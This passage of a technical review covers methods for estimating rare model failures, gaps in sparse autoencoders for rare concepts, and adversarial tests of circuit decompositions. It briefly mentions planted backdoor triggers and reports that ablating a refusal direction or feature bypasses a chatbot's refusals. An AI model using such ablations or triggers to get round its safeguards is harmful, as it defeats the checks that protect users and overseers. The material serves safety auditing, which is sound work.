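Wu and Hilton call this problem low probability estimation. The task is to estimate how often a model's output has a given property over a distribution of inputs, even when such outputs are too rare to appear in a random sample. The property can be complicated. For instance, "the model writes buggy code" could be defined by using a second model to check the code for bugs.

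Their experiments used a simple property, whether a particular token was the model's first choice. They took three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random text, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or unrelated English words. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs to get values close to the true probabilities, against which they could check the estimates. They then chose tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and allowed each estimation method about 65,000 runs of the model.

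Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, in which the event is common, and corrects for the change. If $p(x)$ is the original probability of input $x$ and $q(x)$ is its probability under the new distribution, each occurrence of the event counts as $p(x)/q(x)$ instead of 1. In the earlier example, $t$ is 1 on one input in 100,000 and the circuit "$y=a$" fails on one in 400,000. If the tester draws inputs with $t=1$ half the time, the circuit fails on one in eight. Each failure has a weight of 0.00001/0.5, or 0.00002, so the weighted failure rate is 0.00002/8, which equals the original one in 400,000. Eight hundred samples would produce about 100 failures, while ordinary sampling would need 40 million to produce as many.

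The tester has to know which inputs to make more common. Making $a$ and $b$ more common but leaving $t$ alone would almost certainly produce no failures in 800 samples, and the estimate would be zero. Wu and Hilton chose the new distribution automatically using gradients, which show how a small change in each token would affect the target token's score. One version of their method adjusts the probabilities at each position separately. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, replacing one token at a time, so it can find tokens that matter only in combination. A later section covers gradient search for individual failures.

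The loss for each estimate depends on the ratio of the true probability to the estimate. On the four-layer model, the average loss was 1.48 for the random walk and 1.92 for the separate adjustments, compared with 2.62 for guessing the best constant. A single estimate has a loss of about 1.5 if it is too low by a factor of 3.9 or too high by a factor of 11. The separate adjustments did slightly better on the one-layer model, probably because tokens interact less there.

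Many of the raw estimates were zero, which makes this loss infinite. Wu and Hilton therefore applied a correction formula to every method's estimates before scoring them. They fitted the formula using true probabilities, which a tester examining a new failure would not have.

### Extrapolating from activations

Importance sampling can't succeed unless it finds at least one input that causes the event, which is sometimes practically impossible. For example, if a model computes a cryptographic hash, nobody can deliberately find an input that produces a chosen output, but it is easy to estimate that output's probability by treating the hash as random. For such cases, Wu and Hilton propose activation extrapolation, which fits a distribution to the model's activations on ordinary inputs and calculates how much of that distribution falls in the region that would cause the event.

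The main version of the method takes the activation vector just before the final scores and splits it into two pieces, one along a direction that favours the target token and one containing everything else. It then combines the first piece from each input with the second piece from every other input. About 65,000 real activations give 4.3 billion artificial ones, enough to include some events with a probability of one in a billion.

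The method assumes that the two pieces vary independently, but it guarantees only that they are uncorrelated. It also helps most when both pieces contribute about equally to the event. If one piece alone determines the event, recombination adds nothing, because the extreme value still has to occur in a real sample. On the four-layer model, the average loss was 2.16, worse than with either kind of importance sampling. Extra samples helped only up to a point, which suggests that the independence assumption was the main limit.

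### Multilevel splitting

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same models and data to test multilevel splitting, an older method from physics. It divides one very unlikely event into a series of fairly likely steps. Their version also works on the activations just before the final scores:

1. Start with 2,000 activation vectors from ordinary inputs, and score each by how far the target token is ahead of its strongest rival. Nearly all the scores are negative.
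2. Set a threshold that about 40% of the vectors reach, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors until there are 2,000 again.
4. Move each copy around in small random steps that favour typical activations, rejecting any step that takes it back below the threshold.
5. Repeat with a higher threshold until the threshold reaches zero, where the target token becomes the first choice.

The estimate is the product of the proportions that survived. Twenty rounds at 40% give $0.4^{20}$, or about one in 90 million.

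Parulekar and Liu also replaced the loss. If $q$ is the true probability and $p$ the estimate, theirs is based on

$$B(q,p)=\int_q^p (t-q)\,(t+\varepsilon)^{-\alpha}\,dt .$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. The exponent $\alpha$ sets how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. At 1.5, an estimate ten times too low adds about as much to the loss as one ten times too high. At 2, which is Wu and Hilton's loss apart from $\varepsilon$, the low estimate adds almost five times as much. They rescale the result so that the same relative error counts about equally at every level of rarity. For an audit of catastrophic risks they suggest values from 3 to 6, because missing a real danger is much worse than a false alarm.

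The best method depends on this choice. The table gives average losses for the models with one, two and four layers:

| Method | Equal costs ($\alpha=1.5$) | Low estimates cost more ($\alpha=2$) |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 225 / 443 / 707 | 83,800 / 338,000 / 538,000 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 456 / 453 / 380 | 312,000 / 285,000 / 279,000 |
| Recombined activations | 67 / 54 / 47 | 8 / 2,017 / 857 |
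| Multilevel splitting | 17 / 51 / 28 | 670 / 20,500 / 4,547 |

Recombining activations does better when underestimates are worse than overestimates, because it tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest events. Splitting is less biased overall, but its errors vary more from token to token.

Importance sampling now comes last, but it came first in Wu and Hilton's experiments. Much of the reversal probably comes from scoring estimates of zero as they are, without a correction based on the true answers. Parulekar and Liu also fixed a small bug in the recombination method, which improved its results. The uncorrected ranking is more relevant to a safety test, because testers could mistake an estimate of zero for evidence that the model is safe.

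Splitting can also give estimates that are far too low. It relies on a fitted distribution of typical activations, and the estimate depends on how often that distribution allows extreme values. In a check on 12 target tokens with hexadecimal text, the estimate was at least 1,000 times too low for one token with the default setting and for 11 with a normal distribution. Like recombination, splitting may also reach activations that no text can produce. On the two-layer model, each splitting estimate took about 408 seconds, compared with 1.3 for recombination.

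The benchmark is uncertain for the rarest events. An event with a probability of one in a billion occurs about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so the benchmark's estimate of its probability has a relative standard error of 48%. When Parulekar and Liu removed the least reliable tokens, splitting no longer consistently beat recombination at equal compute. All the evidence comes from small models run on random tokens, and nobody has shown that the methods rank the same way for large models run on natural text.

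### Rare responses to a single prompt

Related methods keep the prompt fixed and estimate the probability $\mu$ that a randomly sampled response is harmful. Ordinary sampling needs about $1/\mu$ responses to produce one harmful example (*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, 2026). *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) applies importance sampling to whole responses. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), importance sampling with 1,000 responses mostly matched ordinary sampling with 10,000.

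*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses a form of splitting that needs no fitted distribution. The model writes many responses at once and stops at intervals. At each stop, the method groups the unfinished responses by how likely they seem to end in the rare event, copies those in thinly populated groups, and drops some from crowded ones. Each response carries a weight, and the copying and dropping leave each group's total weight unchanged. The estimate is therefore correct on average however the responses are grouped, though poor grouping makes it less precise.

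These methods don't search for unusual inputs, so they can't replace the ones above. They could help with a decomposition meant to explain long responses, where the outputs of the network and the decomposition may match for the first hundred words and then differ.

### Disagreement as the rare event

Wu and Hilton and Parulekar and Liu designed their methods to estimate rare outputs of one model. The same definition can also cover a failure of a decomposition. The tester treats the network and the circuit as a single larger model that takes a clean prompt $x$ and a corrupted prompt $\tilde{x}$ and returns both outputs. The rare event is that the outputs differ by more than a threshold $\tau$, and the quantity to estimate is

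$$\Pr_{x,\,\tilde{x}}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(M(x)\,\|\,C(x,\tilde{x})\big)>\tau\Big],$$

where $M$ is the network and $C$ the circuit. Nobody appears to have tried this. Neither group of researchers reports such an experiment, and the survey of related work by Parulekar and Liu doesn't mention one. The closest published test is the direct sampling by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, which can't go far beyond one in a million.

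Their results do offer a way to check an estimator before relying on it. For the indirect object circuit with matched prompts, about one pair in 10,000 has a divergence above 5.34. A tester could confirm that the estimator gets this rate right, then raise the threshold to 10, which no pair in the million reached. Both groups chose their methods' settings similarly, using tokens common enough to count directly. An estimator that is accurate at 5.34 could still be wrong at 10, because the largest failures may have a different cause.

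The methods would need different amounts of adaptation:

- Importance sampling needs the fewest changes. The random walk would favour pairs with a large divergence instead of inputs with a high score for one token. It would have to search over two prompts at once, and each step would require running both the network and the circuit.
- Multilevel splitting could use the divergence as its score and raise the threshold from 1 to 2 and so on up to $\tau$. To work on activations, it would need a fitted distribution for the final activations of the network and circuit together, including how they vary with each other.
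- Recombination is harder to adapt. It doesn't depend on the form of the inputs, as Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* notes, but its fast calculation relies on the event filling a convex region of activation space, one without dents or holes. "The divergence exceeds $\tau$" generally doesn't. "The network prefers Mary and the circuit prefers John" does, so the method might work for specific disagreements like that one.

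Dormant components would be a problem for all three. In the example with $t$, the disagreement is zero on every ordinary input, so a distribution fitted to it would predict that the network and the circuit never disagree. Splitting could not rank the inputs, because none would be closer to failure than any other.

The tester could use the sum $a+b+t$ to score how close each input comes to activating the dormant unit. This gives splitting intermediate levels to work through, but they help only up to a score of 2. A third of the inputs that reach 1 also reach 2, but only one in 100,000 of those reaches 3, because that step requires $t$ to switch from 0 to 1. Splitting saves effort only when a failure can develop gradually. The letters "cf", which trigger one of the planted backdoors in the previous section, are as abrupt a switch as $t$. The poetry trigger may be easier to approach in steps,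 since a news story can be more or less like a poem.

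## Testing learned features on rare concepts

A circuit is a selection of parts the network already has, whereas a sparse autoencoder or transcoder learns its own features from text and so may have none for a concept that the text rarely mentions. This can happen even if the network represents that concept and acts on it. Sampling can show how often a decomposition fails, but testers can also look for these missing features directly.

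### Why rare concepts go missing

Training adjusts an autoencoder to lower its average loss, which combines the reconstruction error with a penalty for using many features at once. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, write this average as

$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i),\qquad \sum_i n_i=N,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of tokens on which the network's $i$-th true feature occurs, $n_i$ is the number of dictionary features spent on it, $L_i$ is the loss whenever it occurs, and $N$ is the size of the dictionary. The model assumes that true features lie at right angles and that each dictionary feature serves only one of them, which real networks violate to some degree. In the simplest case, a missing feature costs 1 each time it occurs, and a learned one costs only the small penalty $\lambda$. The best dictionary then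 consists of the $N$ most frequent features.

With $\lambda=0.1$, giving a feature to a concept that occurs once in ten million tokens lowers the average loss by 0.9/10,000,000, or 0.00000009. Lowering the loss by 0.00009 on a concept that occurs once in 1,000 tokens would reduce the average just as much. Training also provides few examples of the rare concept, about 40 in 400 million tokens. With 4,096 tokens in a batch, about one batch in 2,400 contains an example. The usual quality score is also an average, so it wouldn't reveal a missing feature.

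Rare features are also slow to learn. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) shows that under ordinary training, the same error produces a smaller update for a rarer feature. If a feature's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, training takes at least 16,384 times as long to correct the same share of error for the rarest of 16,384 features as for the most common one.

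Dictionary size also limits which rare concepts get a feature. *Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024) cites an earlier estimate that a concept seen once in a billion tokens may need a dictionary of a billion features. By the same rule, a concept seen once in ten million tokens would need about ten million. The study that made the estimate had found features for some San Francisco neighbourhoods but none for smaller places such as coffee shops and street intersections. Image models have the same problem. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), an autoencoder trained on bird photographs learned no dedicated feature for purple underparts, which very few of the birds have.

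Even a very large dictionary may miss rare concepts because it uses too many of its learned features on common ones. Some features of a network vary continuously, like positions on a circle, and an autoencoder can keep lowering its loss by covering the circle with ever narrower learned features. In a simulation by Michaud and colleagues, a dictionary of 100 million learned features used so many of them on one common feature of this kind that it covered only 3 million distinct features. They don't know whether real autoencoders behave this way. The autoencoders they trained on artificial data did not when the strength of the feature also varied.

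A concept doesn't always need a feature of its own. Features for "chemistry" and "weapon" might together identify chemical weapons. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) counts how many concepts a dictionary could distinguish this way. With 32,768 features and at most two per concept, the limit is about 537 million. But this figure only counts possible combinations, and geometry may prevent a combination from identifying its concept. Suppose harmful requests of some kind lie at 1 and 3 along a line in activation space, with harmless ones at 2. An ordinary ReLU feature is active on one side of a boundary, so any combination of such features that is active at both 1 and 3 is also active at 2, however many features the dictionary has. These results describe what a dictionary could represent, and a trained one may represent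 much less.

### Comparing rare inputs with ordinary ones

To test whether a dictionary covers a rare concept, the tester needs inputs that contain it and a matched set that doesn't, ideally the same sentences with an ordinary concept in its place. The test has four steps:

1. At the tokens where the concept occurs, measure the relative reconstruction error, $\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2/\lVert h\rVert^2$, where $h$ is the network's activation and $\hat h$ the autoencoder's reconstruction. Compare it with the error on the matched inputs.
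2. Put $\hat h$ in place of $h$, run the rest of the network, and measure the KL divergence from its normal output on both sets.
3. Train a probe, which is a simple classifier, to detect the concept from the raw activations. Train others on the reconstructions and on a handful of features.
4. Compare the probes on new examples, including some that express the concept in an unfamiliar way.

The first two steps can give different results. If an activation has a squared length of 100 and the rare concept contributes 1, losing the concept adds only 1% of that squared length to the reconstruction error, but the network's answer may depend entirely on the concept. A large error, on the other hand, does no harm if it lies in directions that later layers don't use.

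The probes help to locate the missing information:

| Raw activations | Reconstructions | A few features | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects it | Detects it | Detects it | The dictionary covers the concept |
| Detects it | Detects it | Misses it | The concept is spread over many features |
| Detects it | Misses it | Misses it | The information is in the error term |
| Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | This layer may not represent the concept in a form the probe can read, or there are too few examples |

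All the probes being compared need the same examples and the same access to the text. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a critical survey of 138 studies, describes a case where classifiers built on features had looked better than classifiers built on raw activations, but the advantage shrank when the raw classifiers could also combine information from every token. A successful probe also doesn't show that the network uses the information.

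The survey distinguishes possible causes of failure, which suggest what to check when a dictionary fails the test. The dictionary may contain the right feature, but the encoder, which quickly selects the features to activate, may miss it. A slower search for the best sparse combination of features on that input would reveal this. If the search also fails, the training data, the limit on active features or the form of the features is a more likely cause. An inactive feature does not prove that the concept is absent, because a more specialised feature sometimes activates in place of a general one on some inputs.

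Someone who edits a feature to see what it does should also keep the error term. Write $z$ for the feature activations, $z'$ for the edited ones and $D$ for the matrix that turns features back into activations. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend

$$h' = h + D(z'-z),$$

which changes only the feature. Replacing $h$ with the edited reconstruction would remove the error term as well, so the measured effect would mix the two. The mixing is worst where the reconstruction is worst, which may be on the rare inputs.

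Perfect separation on the collected examples still leaves a gap. Zhang, Lin and colleagues point out that a set of features can be active on every example of a concept and no other example in the data, yet also be active across large regions of activation space where there was no data. (Attackers can search for inputs that activate or silence chosen features, which the next section covers.)

### Refusal in web text and in chats

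Kissane and colleagues (2024) showed early on, in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, that the training text matters. They trained two autoencoders on the same layer of Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chatbot. Each had 32,768 features and was trained on 400 million tokens, taken from general web text for one and from conversations with chatbots for the other.

The target was the model's "refusal direction", the average difference between its activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Earlier research had shown that removing this direction stops a model from refusing. The web-text autoencoder needed more than 32 features to reconstruct the direction better than the chat autoencoder did with one. In a test on 100 harmful instructions, removing that one feature's direction from the network bypassed refusals slightly better than removing the refusal direction itself.

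The web-text autoencoder lacked a feature for harmful instructions, yet it scored nearly as well as the chat autoencoder on the standard measure. On chat data, it preserved 95.1% of the network's predictive performance, measured against setting the layer to zero, while the chat autoencoder preserved 96.2%. The web-text autoencoder did have a feature that seemed to respond to mentions of harm, such as the word "bomb". Kissane and colleagues suspect that harmful text is common on the web but harmful instructions are rare, so the autoencoder's limited set of features didn't include the narrower concept.

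The training text mattered more than the model. An autoencoder trained on the model's activations on chats, before its chatbot training, rebuilt the refusal direction better than one trained on the chatbot's activations on web text. The experiment covered one small model, with a single autoencoder per dataset, so some of the difference could be chance.

### Harmful intent under unfamiliar wording

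In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a larger comparison. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B, a chatbot with 9 billion parameters, to detect whether a user wanted something harmful. They expected features to help, because a probe that used only a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

The training set had 4,046 prompts. Some contained jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. Others contained harmful text but made a harmless request, such as counting the words. The final test used 3,850 prompts from different datasets, with new jailbreaks and new harmless requests.

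Each probe's score is the chance that it rates a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. The probe on raw activations scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on new ones. A probe on a single feature couldn't fit even the training prompts. A probe on about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on new ones.

Probes trained on reconstructions were slightly worse than the raw probe on familiar prompts and much worse on new ones:

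| Autoencoder | Loss on familiar test prompts | Loss on new kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chats | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

A loss of 0.048 means the probe misranks about one pair in 20, instead of about one in 1,000. The loss was about 27 times as large on new prompts as on familiar ones, so a tester who used only familiar prompts would have concluded that the reconstruction kept nearly everything relevant. Fine-tuning on chats closed about half the gap between probes on features and the raw probe, but recovered less than a fifth of what the reconstructions lost.

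The dictionary may have lacked a feature for harmful intent. It is also possible that the network doesn't treat harmful intent as one concept, or that the reconstruction led the probe to rely on different accidental patterns. The raw probe also benefited from the autoencoder. The researchers looked at which features separated harmful from harmless prompts and noticed that only the harmless training prompts included questions. They removed this clue and others before running the comparison. Because of these findings and similar results elsewhere, the group gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

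*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* reports a more mixed result for another concept, whether a question can be answered. Probes on raw activations again beat features on familiar kinds of data, but the features performed inconsistently on new kinds.

### Error terms in attribution graphs

An attribution graph maps how features influence one another and the output on a single prompt. Error terms add back whatever the transcoders miss, so the graph would match the network exactly on that prompt even if the transcoders always output zero.

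A transcoder trained on the earlier network, $y=a+10\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b+t-2)$, using only inputs with $t=0$ could learn just "$y=a$" and have zero error on all of those inputs. When all three inputs are 1, the attribution graph gives the correct output of 11, with 1 coming from the learned feature and 10 from the error term. Nothing in an attribution graph leads into an error term, so 91% of the output is unexplained and a reader can't trace it back to $t$.

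In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) studied unsafe prompts and measured how much their graphs relied on error terms. On ten samples from Llama-2-7B-chat, the KL divergence from the real model averaged 0.0014 with error terms and 46.96 without them. Giving each of Llama-2's 32,000 tokens the same probability would produce a divergence of at most 10.4, so the features alone matched the model less closely than uniform probabilities would.

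This result is weak evidence about whether unsafe prompts are especially hard to explain, because the researchers didn't run the same comparison on ordinary prompts. Each transcoder had only 4,096 features, no more than the number of dimensions in the vectors it reconstructed, so it may have done badly on all prompts. The error correction also stood in for attention and other parts of the network that the graph didn't represent separately, so removing it may have removed more than the transcoders' mistakes.

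Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, make the missing comparison between new and familiar material. They edited one fact in Gemma-2-2B, for example changing the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome, and then studied the edited model with a transcoder trained on the original. This resembles a planted behaviour because the researchers know exactly which fact the transcoder was not trained on.

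They used two scores that Ameisen and colleagues had introduced. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt rather than to error terms. The completeness score is the average share of each part's direct input that doesn't come from error terms. If a tenth of the influence comes from error terms at each of three steps, completeness is 0.9 but the replacement score is 0.9³, or 0.73.

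Across 20 edits, the replacement score fell by a median of about 0.3 on the edited facts and on paraphrases of them. Completeness fell by only about 0.06. Neither changed much on neighbouring facts, which had the same relation and original answer but a different subject, so checking the transcoder on other facts about Paris would not have revealed the problem.

Friedman and Song also fine-tuned the transcoder on the edited model's activations over general encyclopedia text, but the replacement score did not recover. That is what the frequency argument predicts, since a single fact would contribute almost nothing to the average loss. However, an artificial edit may change the weights in a way that ordinary learning would not, so the score might fall less for a rare fact that the network learned naturally. The drop is also useful in itself, because it revealed the problem on the affected prompts.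 (A later section covers using reconstruction error as an alarm while a model is in use.)

### Adding the missing features

The most direct remedy is to train on more text about the rare concept. Muhamed and colleagues start with a few examples, search the network's training text for similar passages, and fine-tune a general autoencoder on those passages. If the search raises a concept's frequency from one in 10 million tokens to one in 10,000, 8 million tokens contain 800 examples of it instead of about one.

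They tested this on a classifier that had to tell professors' biographies from nurses'. In its training data every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so the classifier learned to rely on gender. The researchers used five example biographies to find 8 million tokens of related text, fine-tuned the autoencoders, and removed the features most responsible for the reliance on gender. They then measured accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of gender and profession did worst:

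| Method | Worst-group accuracy | After retraining the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 24.4% | – |
| General autoencoders | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Specialised autoencoders | 88.5% | 89.5% |

The specialised features were much better at first, but retraining the classifier after the removal almost eliminated their advantage. They helped more when the general dictionary was poor. With an eighth of the features, the general version reached 57.1% after retraining, while the specialised version reached 88.5%. In both cases the researchers first needed examples of the subject, and they acknowledge that unrepresentative examples could produce a dictionary that misses the relevant concepts.

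Another remedy changes the loss so that large errors count for more. Muhamed and colleagues use a tilted loss,

$$\frac1t\,\ln\!\Big(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{tL_i}\Big),$$

where $L_i$ is the loss on example $i$ in a batch of $N$. As $t$ approaches zero this becomes the ordinary average, and as $t$ grows it approaches the largest loss. If 999 examples have a loss of 0.1 and one has a loss of 10, the average is 0.11, but the tilted loss is 3.1 at $t=1$ and 9.3 at $t=10$. In a small test model, tilting reduced the largest errors and the errors on rare tokens, at the cost of a slightly higher average error.

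A tilted loss doesn't require anyone to name the concept, but the training text must contain it. For a concept seen once in ten million tokens, more than 99.9% of batches would contain no example, and the extra weight would go to whatever else the autoencoder reconstructs badly. The method in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* cancels the effect of frequency on learning speed. It doesn't require a named concept either, but it can also learn only from examples in the training text.

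Some methods require researchers to know how rare the concepts are. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe one that trains features to cover a chosen range of frequencies. On artificial data with 128 true features, it recovered all of them when the range was right and five (3.9%) when it was wrong.

Larger dictionaries have room for rarer concepts, but which ones they learn depends partly on chance. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* compared autoencoders with about 131,000 features that differed only in their random starting values, and found that they shared just 30% of their features. In *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) train a series of autoencoders, each on the errors left by the previous ones. This reconstructed activations better than one large autoencoder with the same total number of features. But each new autoencoder still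 minimises an average error over ordinary text, so training favours correcting the most common remaining errors.

Targeted data is the only remedy that requires someone to name the concept before training, but testing whether the others worked still requires knowing the concept afterwards. This is because nobody can read through ten million features to find a missing concept, and adding it barely changes the average error.

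A tester can roughly estimate how many rare concepts a dictionary has missed by listing some known ones, keeping them out of any targeted data, and measuring what share of them the finished dictionary covers at each level of frequency. If it covers 90% of those seen once in 100,000 tokens but 5% of those seen once in ten million, it has probably missed most other concepts in the rarer group. The estimate could be too optimistic for dangerous concepts, since the ones people think to list may be easier to learn than the ones they don't.

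## Searching for failures by optimisation

Testing a dictionary on a list of known rare concepts covers only the concepts that somebody thought to list. Optimisation doesn't need a list. The tester defines a score for how badly the decomposition fails, and an algorithm raises that score step by step. The algorithm can change the input, or change how much it removes of the parts classed as unimportant in the decomposition.

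### Two searches

A search over inputs looks for

$$\max_{x\in X}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(M(x)\,\|\,C(x)\big),$$

where $M(x)$ is the network's output, $C(x)$ the decomposition's, and $X$ the set of inputs the search may use. If it succeeds, the tester has a specific input on which the decomposition gives a wrong account of the network.

A search over ablations keeps a batch $B$ of inputs fixed and looks for

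$$\max_{m}\;\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x\in B} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(M(x)\,\|\,M_m(x)\big),$$

where $m$ records how much of each unimportant part remains and $M_m$ is the network after the removals. If the output changes a lot, at least one of those parts matters after all. The tester still has no input on which the network does something unexpected, because nobody removes parts of a network in ordinary use.

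An ablation search on ordinary inputs can still show that a circuit may fail on rare ones. Suppose a network computes $y=s+5u-5v$, and $u$ and $v$ are always equal in the discovery set. The circuit "$y=s$" is then exact on that set, and removing both of the other terms together changes nothing. But removing only one of them changes the output by 5 whenever $u$ and $v$ are 1. The circuit has the same error of 5 on a rare input where $u$ is 1 and $v$ is 0.

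Searching over ablations on ordinary inputs can't find a failure that depends on a dormant component. In the earlier network, $y=a+10\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b+t-2)$, $t$ is 0 on every ordinary input, and shrinking the weights on $a$, $b$ and $t$ never raises the ReLU's input above 0, so ablating them doesn't change the output. Only a search over inputs that reaches $a=b=t=1$ will find the failure.

### Adversarial parameter decomposition

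In May 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues published adversarial parameter decomposition, a method that builds an ablation search into the training of a decomposition. It followed two earlier methods. Chrisman and colleagues summarise the first, attribution-based parameter decomposition, as looking for simple sets of weights that add up to the original network, such that the few sets with the most influence on the output for a given input can reproduce that output. Each set took as much memory as the whole network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) replaced these sets with much smaller pieces and tested them by removing random amounts of them. It recovered the known mechanisms in all the toy models its predecessor had used.

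The 2026 method divides each weight matrix $W$ like this:

$$W=\sum_{c} U_c V_c^{\top}+\Delta .$$

Each piece $U_cV_c^{\top}$ is a rank-one matrix. It measures how far the incoming activations point along one direction, $V_c$, and writes that amount along another, $U_c$. A matrix can have more pieces than it has rows or columns, so the method can separate mechanisms that share dimensions. The remainder $\Delta$ is whatever the pieces leave out, so the pieces and $\Delta$ sum exactly to the original matrix.

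A second network reads the first one's activations and gives every piece a causal importance value $g$ at every token position. A value of 1 means that the piece has to stay whole there, and 0 means that it should be possible to remove any amount of it. The remainder always has the value 0. The method then multiplies each piece by a mask

$$m=g+(1-g)\,r,\qquad 0\le r\le 1,$$

so a piece with $g=1$ stays intact whatever $r$ is, one with $g=0$ can take any strength from 0 to 1, and one with $g=0.4$ can't fall below 0.4. Training adjusts the pieces and the importance values together to reduce a weighted sum of five losses:

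| Loss | Weight | What it penalises |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | 0.5 | KL divergence from the original network when an optimiser picks $r$ to do the most damage |
| Stochastic reconstruction | 0.5 | the same divergence when $r$ is random |
| Importance minimality | 0.0002 | high importance values, so that few pieces count as necessary at any position |
| Frequency minimality | 0.0001 | pieces that are important at many positions |
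| Remainder size | 10,000,000 | large entries in $\Delta$ |

The fourth loss penalises one piece that is important at half of all positions slightly more than two pieces that are each important at a quarter. This pushes training to split a piece that does two unrelated jobs. Without some pressure towards simple pieces, the whole network could count as a single piece and would not need to be split at all.

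### Why every combination has to be removable

The first two losses are stricter than an ordinary circuit test, which removes all the unimportant parts at once. Under these losses, removing any combination of unimportant parts, by any amount, should not change the output. In the example with $u$ and $v$, the two cancelling terms pass the ordinary test but fail the stricter one, so the method has to label both as important.

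The stricter rule also prevents a kind of cheating. A decomposition could contain a separate invented piece for each training input, which produces the right output on that input and is declared unimportant on all others. If the test removes every unimportant piece, only the invented piece for that input remains and the match is perfect. This decomposition is a lookup table, and Bushnaq and colleagues point out that it could be built without looking inside the network. It fails if the test leaves some of the other invented pieces in place, because they interfere.

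Under the stricter rule, explanations of different inputs can also be combined. If one set of pieces explains the first input and another set explains the second, a network containing both sets should still give roughly the right output on each. Without this property, explaining many inputs separately wouldn't explain the network as a whole.

Nobody can test every combination, and random ones can be misleading. Suppose 100 pieces judged unimportant each shift a score by 0.1, half of them up and half down, so that together they cancel. Random values of $r$ typically shift the score by about 0.3, but an optimiser that keeps the 50 positive pieces and removes the 50 negative ones shifts it by 5. The gap widens with the number of pieces because the optimiser chooses shifts that all add up, while random shifts partly cancel.

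The optimiser uses gradient ascent. It calculates how a small change in each $r$ would affect the divergence, moves every $r$ in the direction that increases it, and brings any value that leaves the range from 0 to 1 back into it. To save computation, training makes three such updates per batch and carries the values of $r$ over to the next batch. Training might shape the pieces so that this long-running adversary gets stuck at a point where it can do little harm, so the evaluation starts a fresh adversary on each batch and gives it more updates.

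The sentence "The princess lost her crown" shows how much the choice of ablation can matter. After "lost", the network gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the pieces behind this prediction. When they removed everything outside the selection, six pieces were enough, and the probability rose to 0.895. Random removal raised it to 0.969, but four steps of adversarial removal cut it to below 0.0005.

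When the search had to find pieces that could withstand an adversary, it kept 150, and the probability under attack was 0.443. The six pieces can produce "her", but they don't suppress other pathways that would predict something else. Like the indirect object circuit on sentences that repeat both names, the small circuit is more confident than the network it is meant to explain. Bushnaq and colleagues believe that the same problem affects a large share of published circuits. They did not test those circuits, but the earlier studies they have in mind rarely checked partial or selective removals, so good scores in those studies are not evidence against this belief.

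### Results on a small language model

The test model is the 67-million-parameter one mentioned earlier, in which an average of 205 of the 9,972 active pieces were needed at each token position.

The decomposition does fairly well without an adversary. On new text, the original model has a loss of 2.71, measured as the average negative logarithm of the probability it gives the correct next token. Keeping all the pieces and dropping only the remainder gives 2.72. Randomly removing unimportant pieces gives 2.84, and the versions that remove them outright give between 2.94 and 3.02. But the original model had already reached a loss of 3.02 after 8% of its training, so by this measure the strictest version loses most of what the model learned afterwards.

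Under attack, the match depends on how long the adversary runs:

| Steps of attack | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |
| All decomposed weights set to zero | 67.2 |

After 160 steps, the adversary has found a way of removing "unimportant" pieces that does more than a third as much damage as removing everything. Bushnaq and colleagues call the decomposition somewhat robust at about 20 steps and clearly not robust at 160. The adversary had to choose one value of $r$ for each piece and use it at every position in a batch of 128 texts, so these figures aren't the worst cases for individual inputs. An adversary that could choose separate values for each text would do at least as much damage.

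### How much robustness to ask for

The researchers don't think complete robustness is the right goal. In a network with superposition, the circuits not in use on a given input still add a little noise, which is harmless because it mostly cancels. The 100 small pieces above could be noise of this kind, and an adversary that keeps only the positive contributions turns it into a large error that the intact network would never make. To survive this, a decomposition would have to count all 100 pieces as important, so it would no longer simplify anything.

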